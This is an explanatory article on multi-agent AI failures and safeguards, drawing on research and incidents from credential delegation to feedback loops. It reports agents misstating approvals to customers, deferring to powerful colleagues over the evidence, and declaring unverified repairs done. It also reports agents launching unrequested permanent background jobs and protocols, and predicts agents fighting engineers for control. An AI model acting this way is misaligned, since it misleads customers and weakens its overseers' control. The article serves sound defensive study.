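Many systems instead rely on credentials that expire quickly. This is simpler, but agents can keep access long after the company cancels a task. Suppose each credential lasts 15 minutes, and an agent with a valid credential can issue a new 15-minute one to the next agent. If the company cancels the task just after issuing the first credential but nobody checks for cancellation, each agent can delegate just before its credential expires. With four agents in the chain, the last credential could remain valid until nearly an hour after the cancellation. Requiring each new credential to expire no later than the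 one it came from keeps the limit at 15 minutes.

Revocation can't take back information that an agent has already read. If a specialist agent has opened a personnel file, the contents remain in its conversation, so the software must also stop it from sending them. Revoking permission mid-task can leave work half done. An agent that has canceled an old booking but not yet made the new one may need the lost permission to repair the damage, so a company may want to keep a separate, narrow credential for cleanup.

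### The cost to useful work

The checks take very little time. DelegateGuard takes one or two microseconds per decision, and Muruaga's system nearly always takes less than a quarter of a millisecond. The checks' main drawback is that they refuse some legitimate requests.

Muruaga measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted instruction. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. With strict refusal, the loss ranged from 4 points for travel tasks to nearly 19 for banking. DelegateGuard's perfect record on ordinary tasks is less informative because each of its five workflows had only one legitimate destination, which the researchers had specified in advance.

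Someone at the company has to write these grants and update them as jobs change. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the effects of errors in them. Leaving out the permission to send data blocked all 45 legitimate tasks, while adding one external destination for convenience let 30 of 45 attacks through. A missing permission draws complaints immediately, but an excessive one may go unnoticed for months, so owners are mostly pushed toward broader grants. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy controls can also lead teams to build agents outside the official system, where none of these checks apply.

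## Errors passed along through messages and shared records

Information can change as it passes between agents, even when every agent has permission to see it. An agent that summarizes a meeting has to leave something out, and the next agent often receives only the summary. If the first agent drops a "probably", the second may record a guess as a fact, and a third may act on it. The recorded statement may never have been true, unlike a value from an outdated read, which was once correct.

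### How an inclination became an approval

Ma and colleagues simulated a customer's request for an 18% discount on a contract renewal. Six agents handled it, and only the first could read the transcript of the meeting where staff had discussed it. One run went as follows:

1. In the meeting, a finance manager was personally inclined to support the discount. Only a pricing committee could approve it, and the committee had not received a request.
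2. The first agent summarized the meeting and left out that this was only the manager's inclination.
3. Another agent updated the customer's record and marked the request as reviewed, although nobody had submitted it for review.
4. The next two documents still noted that the discount needed approval.
5. The sales agent combined the documents and sent the customer an email announcing that the company had approved the discount. The same agent had noticed earlier that the approval was missing.

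The status field in the customer record had four options, none of which could show that one manager liked the idea but the committee hadn't seen it. The notes field held only 200 characters, so the agent had to choose what to leave out.

Across ten models, 38 of 150 runs (25.3%) ended with a customer email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval. The agents sent no email in many other runs, so more than a third of the emails customers received were wrong.

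The first summary dropped the manager's uncertainty in 137 of 146 cases (93.8%), but only three of those summaries misstated the decision itself, whereas 43 of 150 customer records did. The decision's status most often changed first in the customer record (41 runs), followed by a later summary (15 runs). The uncertainty usually disappeared in the first summary, and the false approval tended to appear at the next step, when an agent had to pick a status.

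In 50 runs, an agent had to combine the customer record and the summary when the two disagreed. It chose the version closer to a firm commitment in 41 of these runs and the more cautious one in nine, and it never flagged the contradiction.

In 60 of the 96 runs with a handoff error, later agents corrected or stopped the error before the customer saw it. (The other 36 don't correspond exactly to the 38 wrong emails because the researchers scored the two outcomes separately.) Of the 60 catches, 35 came when the sales agent decided whether to send the email. Separately owned agents that write directly to a customer record may have no such checkpoint.

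### Changing the discount workflow

The researchers also varied the workflow, with 30 runs of each version.

| Version | False email | Correct email | No email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| No time pressure | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| More fields in the customer record | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Prefer the more cautious document | 5 | 16 | 9 |

Removing the time pressure reduced false emails mostly because agents sent fewer emails overall. Telling agents to prefer the more cautious document looks better, since it also produced the most correct emails. The extra fields, which recorded details about the approver, seem to have made things worse. Ma and colleagues suggest agents may have treated completed fields as evidence of a completed review. But with only 30 runs per version, chance could explain many of these differences.

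In a fifth version, the software had to ask the approver for the discount's status. The approver was active in 29 of 30 runs, but seven false emails still went out. A correct answer doesn't help if the sales agent works from a document written before the answer arrived.

Strengthening the sales agent's final check still left three false emails in 20 new runs, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. In some of the remaining failures, an old summary overrode a genuine approval. A sounder design would keep the decision in one versioned record and have agents check it just before sending, instead of relying on one another's summaries.

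### Deference to a powerful reporter

Whether an agent checks a claim can depend on who made it. In another of Ma and colleagues' workflows, an agent reviewed a colleague's explanation of a 47-minute payment outage. The colleague blamed an outside vendor, but the company's logs showed that an internal software change had caused the outage. Only the colleague's position varied between runs, with 120 runs for each position.

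| Reporter | Reviewer opened relevant evidence | Reviewer publicly blamed the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president with power over the reviewer | 94 (78.3%) | 24 (20.0%) |
| Senior legal counsel | 111 (92.5%) | 8 (6.7%) |
| Intern | 117 (97.5%) | 2 (1.7%) |
| No stated position | 116 (96.7%) | 5 (4.2%) |

The vice president's influence mainly made reviewers less likely to check the evidence. Reviewers who opened relevant evidence blamed the vendor in only 2 of 438 runs, while those who opened none blamed it in 37 of 42. Reviewers almost never published a conclusion they privately disagreed with. They also closed the vice president's cases fastest, so a manager who tracked only closing times would have rated these reviews the best.

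Deference may not be the whole explanation, because the simulation also made checking riskier for the reviewer when the reporter had power. Opening a restricted record always took 20 minutes, but it also added to the reviewer's "career risk" when the reporter was the vice president. A follow-up of 48 runs tested the reporter's title separately from actual power over the reviewer. The title alone did not raise the error rate. Power raised it by 25 percentage points, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

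*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weigh evidence differently depending on its claimed source, even when that source is unverified. So if a summary wrongly attributes a guess to the finance director, agents that read the summary may trust the guess more than they would have trusted the original.

The fix for the outage workflow required a separate checker to compare the proposed cause with the logs before the reviewer could record it. The checker did not receive the reporter's claim. In 20 new runs, every report was completed and none blamed the vendor.

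### Sending work to the wrong reviewer

Agents can also accept other agents' claims about their abilities. Ma and colleagues had a coordinating agent choose one of three others to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year. Each candidate described its ability and how long it would need. The contract broke a company policy by letting the vendor's subcontractors handle data in any country, but only the legal agent could read that policy.

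The coordinator chose a different reviewer in 149 of 240 runs (62.1%), usually a general analyst. The legal agent caught the problem in 84.1% of its reviews and the analyst in 35.4%.

The coordinator made this choice because it had a 12-hour deadline and the legal agent's instructions led that agent to give a realistic estimate of several days. When the researchers removed the deadline, misrouted contracts fell from 23 in 30 to 6 in 30.

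The error was then hard to spot because the summary form had no field for the reviewer's name. The agent responsible for final approval received the reviewer's identity in only nine runs. That agent was still generally cautious, and the unresolved problem got past every later step in only six of the 240 runs.

The repair added a rule that a contract could be approved only with evidence of a real legal review of that contract. In 20 new runs, the agents signed none of the contracts and escalated them all. Every one of these contracts was defective, so the test didn't show whether the new rule would delay sound ones.

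### Several agents, one source

In false corroboration, several agents repeat one source and appear to confirm it independently. For example, purchasing, product and finance agents might each recommend a supplier after reading the same dashboard. An approving agent then records that three departments agree. If the dashboard is wrong, all three recommendations are wrong. Ma and colleagues define this failure but don't test it.

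A standard statistical formula, which *SCAFFOLD* (2026) uses as an illustration, gives a sense of how little such agreement is worth. If n reports all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent reports. Three reports with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 3/2.6, or about 1.15. A hundred are worth only about 1.25. In practice nobody is likely to know ρ, so the formula is better as a warning than as a way to score evidence.

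A company can instead trace each report to its original sources. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) counts reports u and v as independent only if each has at least one accepted original source and they have none in common:

Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅.

The three recommendations fail this test because they all use the dashboard as a source. The test is strict, since two reports with many separate sources fail if they share even one.

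Records that seem independent can share a source. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) examined 450 software packages from the npm registry and 300 from PyPI. About 16% of the npm packages and 32% of the PyPI packages seemed to have three independent records of where they came from, but in every case two of the three records came from GitHub, where an attacker could forge both by compromising one repository.

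*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that tracing sources also has limits, because documents that list different sources may still depend on a common source that nobody recorded, and participants can falsify the lists.

Having a judge review agents' reports doesn't necessarily prevent these errors. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted a rumor more than half the time, both when they voted and when a judge that could read the original material reviewed their reports.

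Agents also rarely seem to check one another's facts. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organizations and kept private files. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after reading only the text that another agent had quoted. In some scenarios only one agent had web access, so the others couldn't easily have checked. The researchers also relied largely on automated labels, which may have missed some checks.

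### Facts that only one agent has

A group can also go wrong because it never accepts a correct fact. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the facts that favor the first candidate, but individual agents hold other facts that make the second the better choice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) explains that human groups often fail such tasks because members don't share and combine the information they hold separately.

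Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind about hiring, investments and property. After a discussion, each agent voted for one of two options. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. These groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because the facts all four agents had in common pointed to the wrong option.

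These percentages don't show whether agents kept their facts to themselves or mentioned them without persuading the others. An earlier study, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), found that GPT-4.1 agents mostly failed to mention the unshared facts. But a correct view can also lose after an agent states it, as happened in one forecasting run in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where agents criticized one another's answers.

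Making agents more willing to believe one another could create the opposite problem. Anthropic also tested an agent that chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic argues that simply raising or lowering trust fixes one failure but worsens the other. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that a model can at least partly avoid this trade-off by judging which sources deserve trust.

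Separately owned agents may never have such a discussion. If a support agent learns that a customer is about to leave and no shared record has a place for that information, the sales agent can't take it into account.

### Communication failures in designed teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the best-known catalog of such problems. It sorts the failures of seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks into 14 kinds, six of which concern how agents work with one another. The examples below are invented.

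| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Restarting a conversation and losing its context | An agent asks again for details the customer has already given |
| Not asking for clarification | An agent guesses which of two accounts a request concerns |
| Drifting from the task | An agent with a refund to check starts rewriting the refund policy |
| Withholding information | An agent finds that a supplier has closed but doesn't tell the purchasing agent |
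| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent sends an invoice after another has reported an error in it |
| Acting against its own reasoning | An agent concludes that a payment needs approval, then pays it |

Ma and colleagues later examined some of the same runs and found another case in which an agent treated a tentative statement as fact. One agent reported that it couldn't yet run a test because a software library was missing, and included the output it expected. The planning agent mistook this prediction for a real result and declared the repair verified.

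The seven systems were all designed as teams. Shekkizhar and colleagues found further problems when agents worked for different parties. The agents could look each other up in a directory but contacted each other mainly when the task's wording indicated that another agent held something they needed. One legal agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent, which it had never contacted, had the file. Separately owned agents in one company have more in common than the agents in this study, some of which represented competitors, but their instructions may also omit which agent has what information.

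### Shared memory as an unplanned channel

Agents can also pass information to one another without sending messages. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a shared store of software packages, as Anderson describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler case in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and access to one shared space for saving notes. Their instructions presented the space as the agent's own and didn't mention other agents.

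Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and the second had to add up those of 659838 (39). Both then had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. An agent could find the answer only by reading an intermediate result that its partner had saved.

A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol without seeing the original software or results. The table gives the number of valid runs in which both agents found the joint answer.

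| Model | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34 of 50 | Too few valid runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

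In a follow-up, the researchers gave each GPT-6 Astra agent a truly private store with identical instructions. Joint successes fell from 49 of 50 to none in the original software and from 47 of 50 to none in the rebuilt version, so the shared store was the channel.

In the main experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely or never saved their own half to the shared store. When the researchers put the partner's result there beforehand, all four models tested, including these two, found and used it almost every time, so the low scores didn't come from an inability to use shared notes.

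The agents' instructions also told them to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without those words, a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry in 1 of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50, in both versions. The agents still looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, but not after their partner had written to it. An owner could easily add or remove such an instruction without realizing that it affects contact with other agents.

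GPT-6 Astra agents saved their results just as often when the store was private, which suggests that they were keeping notes. There is no evidence that the agents meant to communicate. The shared store didn't show who had written an entry, so an agent could mistake another's number for its own earlier work. One agent with a self-contained problem read a value of 77 that another had saved under the same name. It recognized the value as wrong because it could work out the correct answer, 52, itself. The paired agents couldn't check each other's halves this way, so a wrong number would probably have ended up in their answers, though the study didn't test this.

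The tasks also made sharing unusually easy because they named both halves of the problem, which gave agents an obvious name to save under and look for. Every agent in a run used the same model. Agents succeeded less often when the second researcher worded the tasks, with GPT-6 Astra succeeding only 13 times out of 50. Agents from different departments would seldom choose matching names by chance, but a company's customer database gives them all the same field names. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving agents separate storage unless sharing is intended, and recording the author of every entry.

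## Feedback loops between agents

In a feedback loop, one agent's action changes what other agents observe, and their response changes what the first agent observes. A mistake therefore comes back to agents it has already reached, whereas in a chain it reaches each agent once. Loops fail in two main ways. In runaway growth, every trip around the loop pushes a value further in the same direction. In oscillation, agents overcorrect a value, so it swings back and forth around its target.

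### How two pricing rules raised a book to $23 million

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen was looking for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics textbook. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, priced at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen tracked the prices of the two new copies as they rose each day and used them to work out the sellers' pricing rules.

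Each seller's software set its price from the other's. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook, according to UPI (2011). A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Undercutting a competitor slightly is an ordinary strategy, but pricing above one is stranger. Lu quotes Eisen's likely explanation in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Bordeebook probably didn't own the book and planned to buy a copy if somebody ordered one, so it needed a margin above profnath's price.

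After one full cycle, each price had therefore been multiplied by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

That is growth of 26.8% a day, which doubles a price about every three days. Starting from bordeebook's $2,198,177.95, the formula predicts about $2,788,233 after one cycle and $3,536,675 after two. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes Eisen's record of the next day, when both copies cost nearly $2.8 million before the more expensive one rose to $3,536,675.57. Ten cycles give almost exactly $23,698,655.93, the peak that The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) dates to April 18. At this rate a price takes about six weeks to rise from $100 to $2.2 million, so the loop had probably been running for more than a month before Eisen saw it.

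Engineers call the factor 1.2684 the loop gain, which is how much a change is multiplied each time it goes around the loop. The change grows if the gain is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. To bring the gain below 1, profnath would have had to charge less than 78.7% of bordeebook's price. Neither rule causes growth alone, because each program changes its own price once and then stops if the other seller's price stays fixed. A seller who tested the software against a fixed price would therefore have found nothing wrong.

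Digital Trends quotes Eisen as saying that the programs had no "built-in sanity check" on their prices. If either seller had set a maximum price, even a high one, the climb would have ended, because the other seller's price would have stopped rising soon afterwards.

The prices eventually fell to $106.23 and $134.97. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, profnath noticed the high prices, while UPI reports Eisen's guess that an Amazon employee stepped in. The higher price was again 1.27 times the lower one, which suggests that bordeebook's rule was still running. The prices would have started climbing again unless profnath's rule had changed.

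Teams in one company can build a similar loop without competing. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 10% more than the sales forecast as a safety margin, and a forecasting agent treats recent orders as a sign of demand. The loop gain is 1.1, so orders double in just over seven cycles even if sales stay flat. The loop breaks if the forecasting agent uses actual sales instead of orders. Retry storms, in which programs resend failed requests to an overloaded service, are another example of runaway growth.

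### Corrections that overshoot

Oscillation can start when agents correct an error using old information. Let e(t) be the number of surplus servers at step t, with a negative number meaning a shortage. A controller, which is a program that keeps adjusting a setting toward a target, removes a share g of the surplus it observes. But its reading is one step old, so

e(t + 1) = e(t) − g·e(t − 1).

Suppose demand suddenly falls and leaves 100 surplus servers. A controller with g = 0.6 overshoots a little and then settles. Now suppose two teams, unaware of each other, have each deployed such a controller for the same servers. Both controllers observe the same surplus and each removes 60% of it, so together they act as one controller with g = 1.2.

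| Step | Surplus with one controller | Surplus with two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | −20 |
| 3 | −20 | −140 |
| 4 | −44 | −116 |
| 6 | −6 | 191 |
| 9 | 9 | −255 |
| 12 | −6 | 333 |

A square-root rule explains the difference. Look for solutions in which the error multiplies by a constant r at each step, so that e(t) = rᵗ. Substituting this into the equation gives

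r² − r + g = 0.

The two solutions for r always multiply to g. When g is above 1/4, they are complex numbers of equal size, √g, so the error swings from one side to the other and the swings change by a factor of √g per step on average. With one controller, g is 0.6 and the swings shrink by about 22.5% a step (√0.6 ≈ 0.775). With two, g is 1.2 and they grow by about 9.5% a step (√1.2 ≈ 1.095).

The controllers' combined g must stay below 1, so two identical controllers are safe only if each has g below 0.5, and ten only if each has g below 0.1. A team therefore can't choose a safe setting for its own agent without knowing how many other agents are correcting the same thing. In a real system, the swings stop growing when they reach a limit such as the maximum number of servers the company can rent, but they may continue at that size.

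### Delay, damping and waiting periods

If two controllers with g = 0.6 had current readings, the error would die out. The equation would be e(t + 1) = (1 − 1.2)·e(t), so each step would reduce the error to a fifth of its size and reverse its sign. When readings are d steps old, the error dies out only if the controllers' total gain is below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). This limit falls as the readings get older.

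| Age of the reading in steps | Highest total gain that still settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | just under 2 |
| 1 | just under 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

Even a single controller with g = 0.6 produces growing swings when its reading is three steps old. The effect of a delay depends on the age of the reading relative to the time between actions. An agent that acts every minute on a dashboard running five minutes behind is using a reading five steps old (d = 5), while the same delay hardly affects an agent that acts every hour.

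Damping means correcting a smaller share of the error each time. In the one-step case, a single controller with g = 0.25 approaches the target without swinging past it. But damping also slows the response when demand really does change.

With a waiting period, a controller waits after each action until its readings include the effect. If both controllers act at the same moment and then skip a step, their readings are up to date whenever they act, and a fifth of the error remains after each round. If they take alternate steps, only one acts at a time, and the system behaves like the single controller in the first table. So waiting helps even when the two teams haven't coordinated it. But four such controllers acting together would remove 240% of the error in each round, and the swings would grow despite the wait.

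A better solution is usually to give each setting one controller and have other agents send it requests. If several agents must act directly, they can share a list of corrections in progress. If an agent finds 100 surplus servers and the list shows that another agent is already removing 60, it removes only the other 40.

The equation assumes that g stays constant, which may not hold for language-model agents. If a first correction seems to have had no effect, an agent may try a stronger one. If the reading was just slow to update, the agent has raised the gain when the delay already made overcorrection more likely.

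### Controllers that neither team can see

Controllers can also interfere with each other when they adjust different settings. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) describes two such controllers, each of which works well alone. An application company rents two virtual servers from a cloud provider, and once a minute its load balancer moves traffic toward the less busy server. The provider's power-saving program also runs once a minute, speeding up busy processors and slowing down idle ones.

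Suppose server 1 becomes slightly too busy. The load balancer moves some of its traffic away just as the power-saving program speeds the server up. Either change alone would have been about right, but together they leave server 1 more underused than it had been overloaded. Both programs then make larger corrections in the opposite direction. Soon all the traffic is swinging between the two servers, and the application has lost half its capacity. This can happen even if the programs start out of sync, because clocks that run at slightly different speeds eventually line up.

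Ford called the example "perhaps contrived" and the whole paper speculative. The example is still a useful warning, because a lock or version check would not help. The load balancer changes only traffic and the power-saving program changes only processor speed, so neither overwrites the other's work. Ford also pointed out that standard methods for keeping controllers stable assume that someone can describe all of them, but competing cloud companies keep their algorithms secret. Teams in one company don't have that reason for secrecy, so someone could at least collect the descriptions.

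Telecommunications companies face a similar problem with the programs that control radio networks. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) review research on this problem and find that most existing safeguards rely on fixed rules, which may block an action or undo it after performance has dropped. They find no general method for keeping independently developed controllers compatible as conditions change.

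### A Kubernetes cycle of eviction and replacement

*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop taken from a reported Kubernetes failure. A company ran ten copies of a program, called pods in Kubernetes, on five machines. Some were "spot" machines, which are cheaper but which the cloud provider can take back. The company had configured Kubernetes to spread the pods evenly across the five machines and also evenly between spot and ordinary machines, with a difference of at most one pod in each case. No arrangement can do both, because an even spread across machines puts two pods on each, and five machines can't divide equally into two kinds.

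The scheduler, which places pods on machines, treated these rules as preferences. It had a further preference for ordinary machines, and found places for all ten pods. But another program, the descheduler, treated the spreading rules as requirements. The following cycle then repeated without end:

1. The descheduler evicted pods that broke the spreading rules.
2. The deployment controller, which keeps the number of pods at ten, created replacements.
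3. The scheduler placed the replacements, and the arrangement broke the rules again.

All three programs followed their settings. The remedy is to give the scheduler and the descheduler compatible rules. Damping would not have fixed this loop, because no program overcorrected, and acting less often would only have slowed the evictions. Agents that keep reversing each other's work because their owners gave them opposed instructions likewise need compatible instructions.

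Liu and colleagues point out that different teams often configure these controllers. They collected 16 failures that arose from interactions within or between controllers, or between controllers and events such as a machine breaking down. Four of the eight they studied in detail involved oscillation. They picked the cases from failure reports, talks and documentation, so these numbers don't measure how common such loops are.

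One of the eight was a case of runaway growth. New pods used a lot of processor time while they started up, and the autoscaler, which adds pods when processor use is high, treated this as customer demand. It kept adding pods until it reached the maximum, more than 150 in the original report. The maximum limited the waste but didn't remove the loop. In a similar case, the autoscaler slowly removed the extra pods once they had finished starting.

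Kivi is a program that looks for such failures by modeling the controllers and trying every order in which they could act. The eviction cycle appeared with three machines and six pods, and none of the cases needed a larger cluster, so a small test may be enough to find many loops between conventional controllers. Language-model agents are harder to test this way because nobody can list everything an agent might do in response to a given reading.

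### The flash crash of May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US stock prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) is the official account, written by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, with staff of the SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's main findings.

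At 2:32 PM, on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 stock index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume would normally keep a large seller from overwhelming the market, but only if high volume means there are plenty of willing buyers.

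High-frequency traders, which buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's algorithm sold faster in response. According to *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the official report describes a growth loop, in which selling raised the volume, which in turn sped up the selling.

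As a rough calculation, suppose each contract the algorithm sold led to m contracts of trading in the next minute. The algorithm would then sell another 0.09m contracts, so the loop gain is 0.09m. Selling accelerates without limit only if the gain exceeds 1, which requires m to be above about 11. With m = 5, the gain is 0.45, and the algorithm's selling would level off at 1.8 times its rate without the loop. The rapid trading among high-frequency traders suggests that m may have been large, although they were also passing on contracts from other sellers.

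By 2:45:28 the E-mini market had less than 1% of the buy orders it had held that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still submit and cancel orders during the pause, and prices steadied as soon as trading resumed. The fund's algorithm had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by then, so the recovery didn't require it to finish selling.

Individual stocks took longer to recover. Many investors had stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls far enough, and these pushed some prices down further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were close to normal again by 3:08.

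Researchers still disagree about the cause. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini account and found that high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded as prices fell. The high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. On this evidence, the main problem was a very large sale in a market with little capacity to absorb it, and the loop may only have made the fall worse. But this research is not fully independent of the official report, because the report drew on an early version of it and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

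Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Traders normally keep prices consistent between markets by buying in one and selling in another. If they stop, a large seller can reach only the buyers in its own market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices in different markets stopped matching just before the crash, and the stocks whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. The paper calls its evidence "suggestive". US authorities also accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Researchers have disputed how much his orders mattered.

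Whatever started the crash, interactions between algorithms can "quickly erode liquidity", according to the official report quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Liquidity is the market's ability to absorb trades without large price changes. The fund's algorithm treated trading volume as a measure of liquidity, although its own sales raised the volume. A company's agent can similarly mistake other agents' activity, such as support tickets or database queries, for customer demand.

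The comparison has limits. Firms in a market trade anonymously and can stop buying when they fear losses, which is part of why prices fell so far. A company can require its agents to identify themselves and order them all to stop. A fairly direct equivalent of the five-second pause is to block automated changes to a service briefly so that every agent's readings can catch up. But every trade on an exchange passes through one system, and many companies have no such place to impose a pause.

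### Conversations between language-model agents

Language-model agents can also form loops by answering one another. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks on the open-source agent software OpenClaw. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

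A researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents did so for about an hour, then shut down the scheduled jobs that relayed the messages. During that hour, they also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and Flux set up another job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

The researcher tried three other ways of starting a loop:

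- Ash had to keep checking its files until nothing changed. It found one changed file, waited about three minutes and stopped.
- Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and also monitor that file. It started two background programs that would run forever, and reported that the setup was complete. Asked about doing the same for ten files, it listed the problems this would cause but left the two programs running.
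- Ash and Flux had to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the imaginary copy's. Ash identified the mistake but didn't step in. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

An agent can also get stuck in a loop by itself. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept replying to messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. Its owners eventually limited it to unread messages.

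Loop gain also applies to conversations. Suppose n agents share a channel and each replies to any given message with probability p. Each message then leads to p(n − 1) replies on average. With two agents and p = 0.95, a conversation lasts 20 messages on average. If both always reply, it never ends. With three agents that always reply, the number of messages doubles each round and reaches 1,024 in the tenth. With six agents, p must be below 0.2 for the average number of messages to fall each round, so instructions to reply only when necessary have to work quite well.

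The experiment shows that language-model agents can leave a loop without help, which the two booksellers' programs could not do. However, the agents took an hour to do so, and by then they had created permanent background jobs. The researchers set out to cause loops and tested only one pair of agents, which both ran on Kimi K2.5 and had the same owner, so the results don't show how often loops arise in ordinary use.

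Loops can also be hard to recognize from outside. The researchers designed the experiment after an earlier incident in which two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly. Their owner panicked and took Flux down, but a person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages.

### Agents that repair live systems

Some engineers want agents to respond first when a live service fails, and to call a person only if they can't fix it. Such an agent is a controller that reads the state of the service, changes something and reads the state again, so it has to diagnose the effects of its own repairs as well as the original failure.

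In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects these agents to handle many incidents well. The danger is that they will try to fix an incident they can't handle and make it worse, with people joining only after several attempts have failed. Those people then have to understand the original fault, the effects of each attempted repair, and the behavior of agents that are still making changes. Hochstein imagines engineers "fighting the agents" for control of the system.

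Hochstein predicts this but doesn't report a case of it. Conventional automation has caused similar trouble, as when AWS's load balancers kept removing healthy servers during the DynamoDB outage. Language-model agents could be harder to stop if several teams own them and no single switch turns them all off. Hochstein also argues that more capable models will make agents' behavior more complex, and so harder for people to predict. But better models might also detect sooner that a repair isn't working.

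*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) presents a repair system for Kubernetes that guards against oscillation and repeated repairs. A planner, which can be a set of fixed rules or a language model, reads a summary of the problem and proposes one of four actions: adding one copy of a program, adding a tenth of a processor, evicting one pod, or going back to an earlier version of the program. Conventional software then checks the proposal and carries it out, so the planner never changes the cluster itself.

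Several of these restrictions correspond to terms in the two-controller calculation. The small, fixed actions limit the gain. If two agents can each add or remove only one server per step, and their readings are one step old, they can overshoot by only two or three servers, however large the original error, but they need 50 steps to correct a shortage of 100. ARBITER also limits how many repairs can run at once and blocks duplicate repairs of the same target. After adding a copy or more processor time, it monitors the program for a set period and undoes the change if the pods become less healthy. In the tested version, every repair also needed approval.

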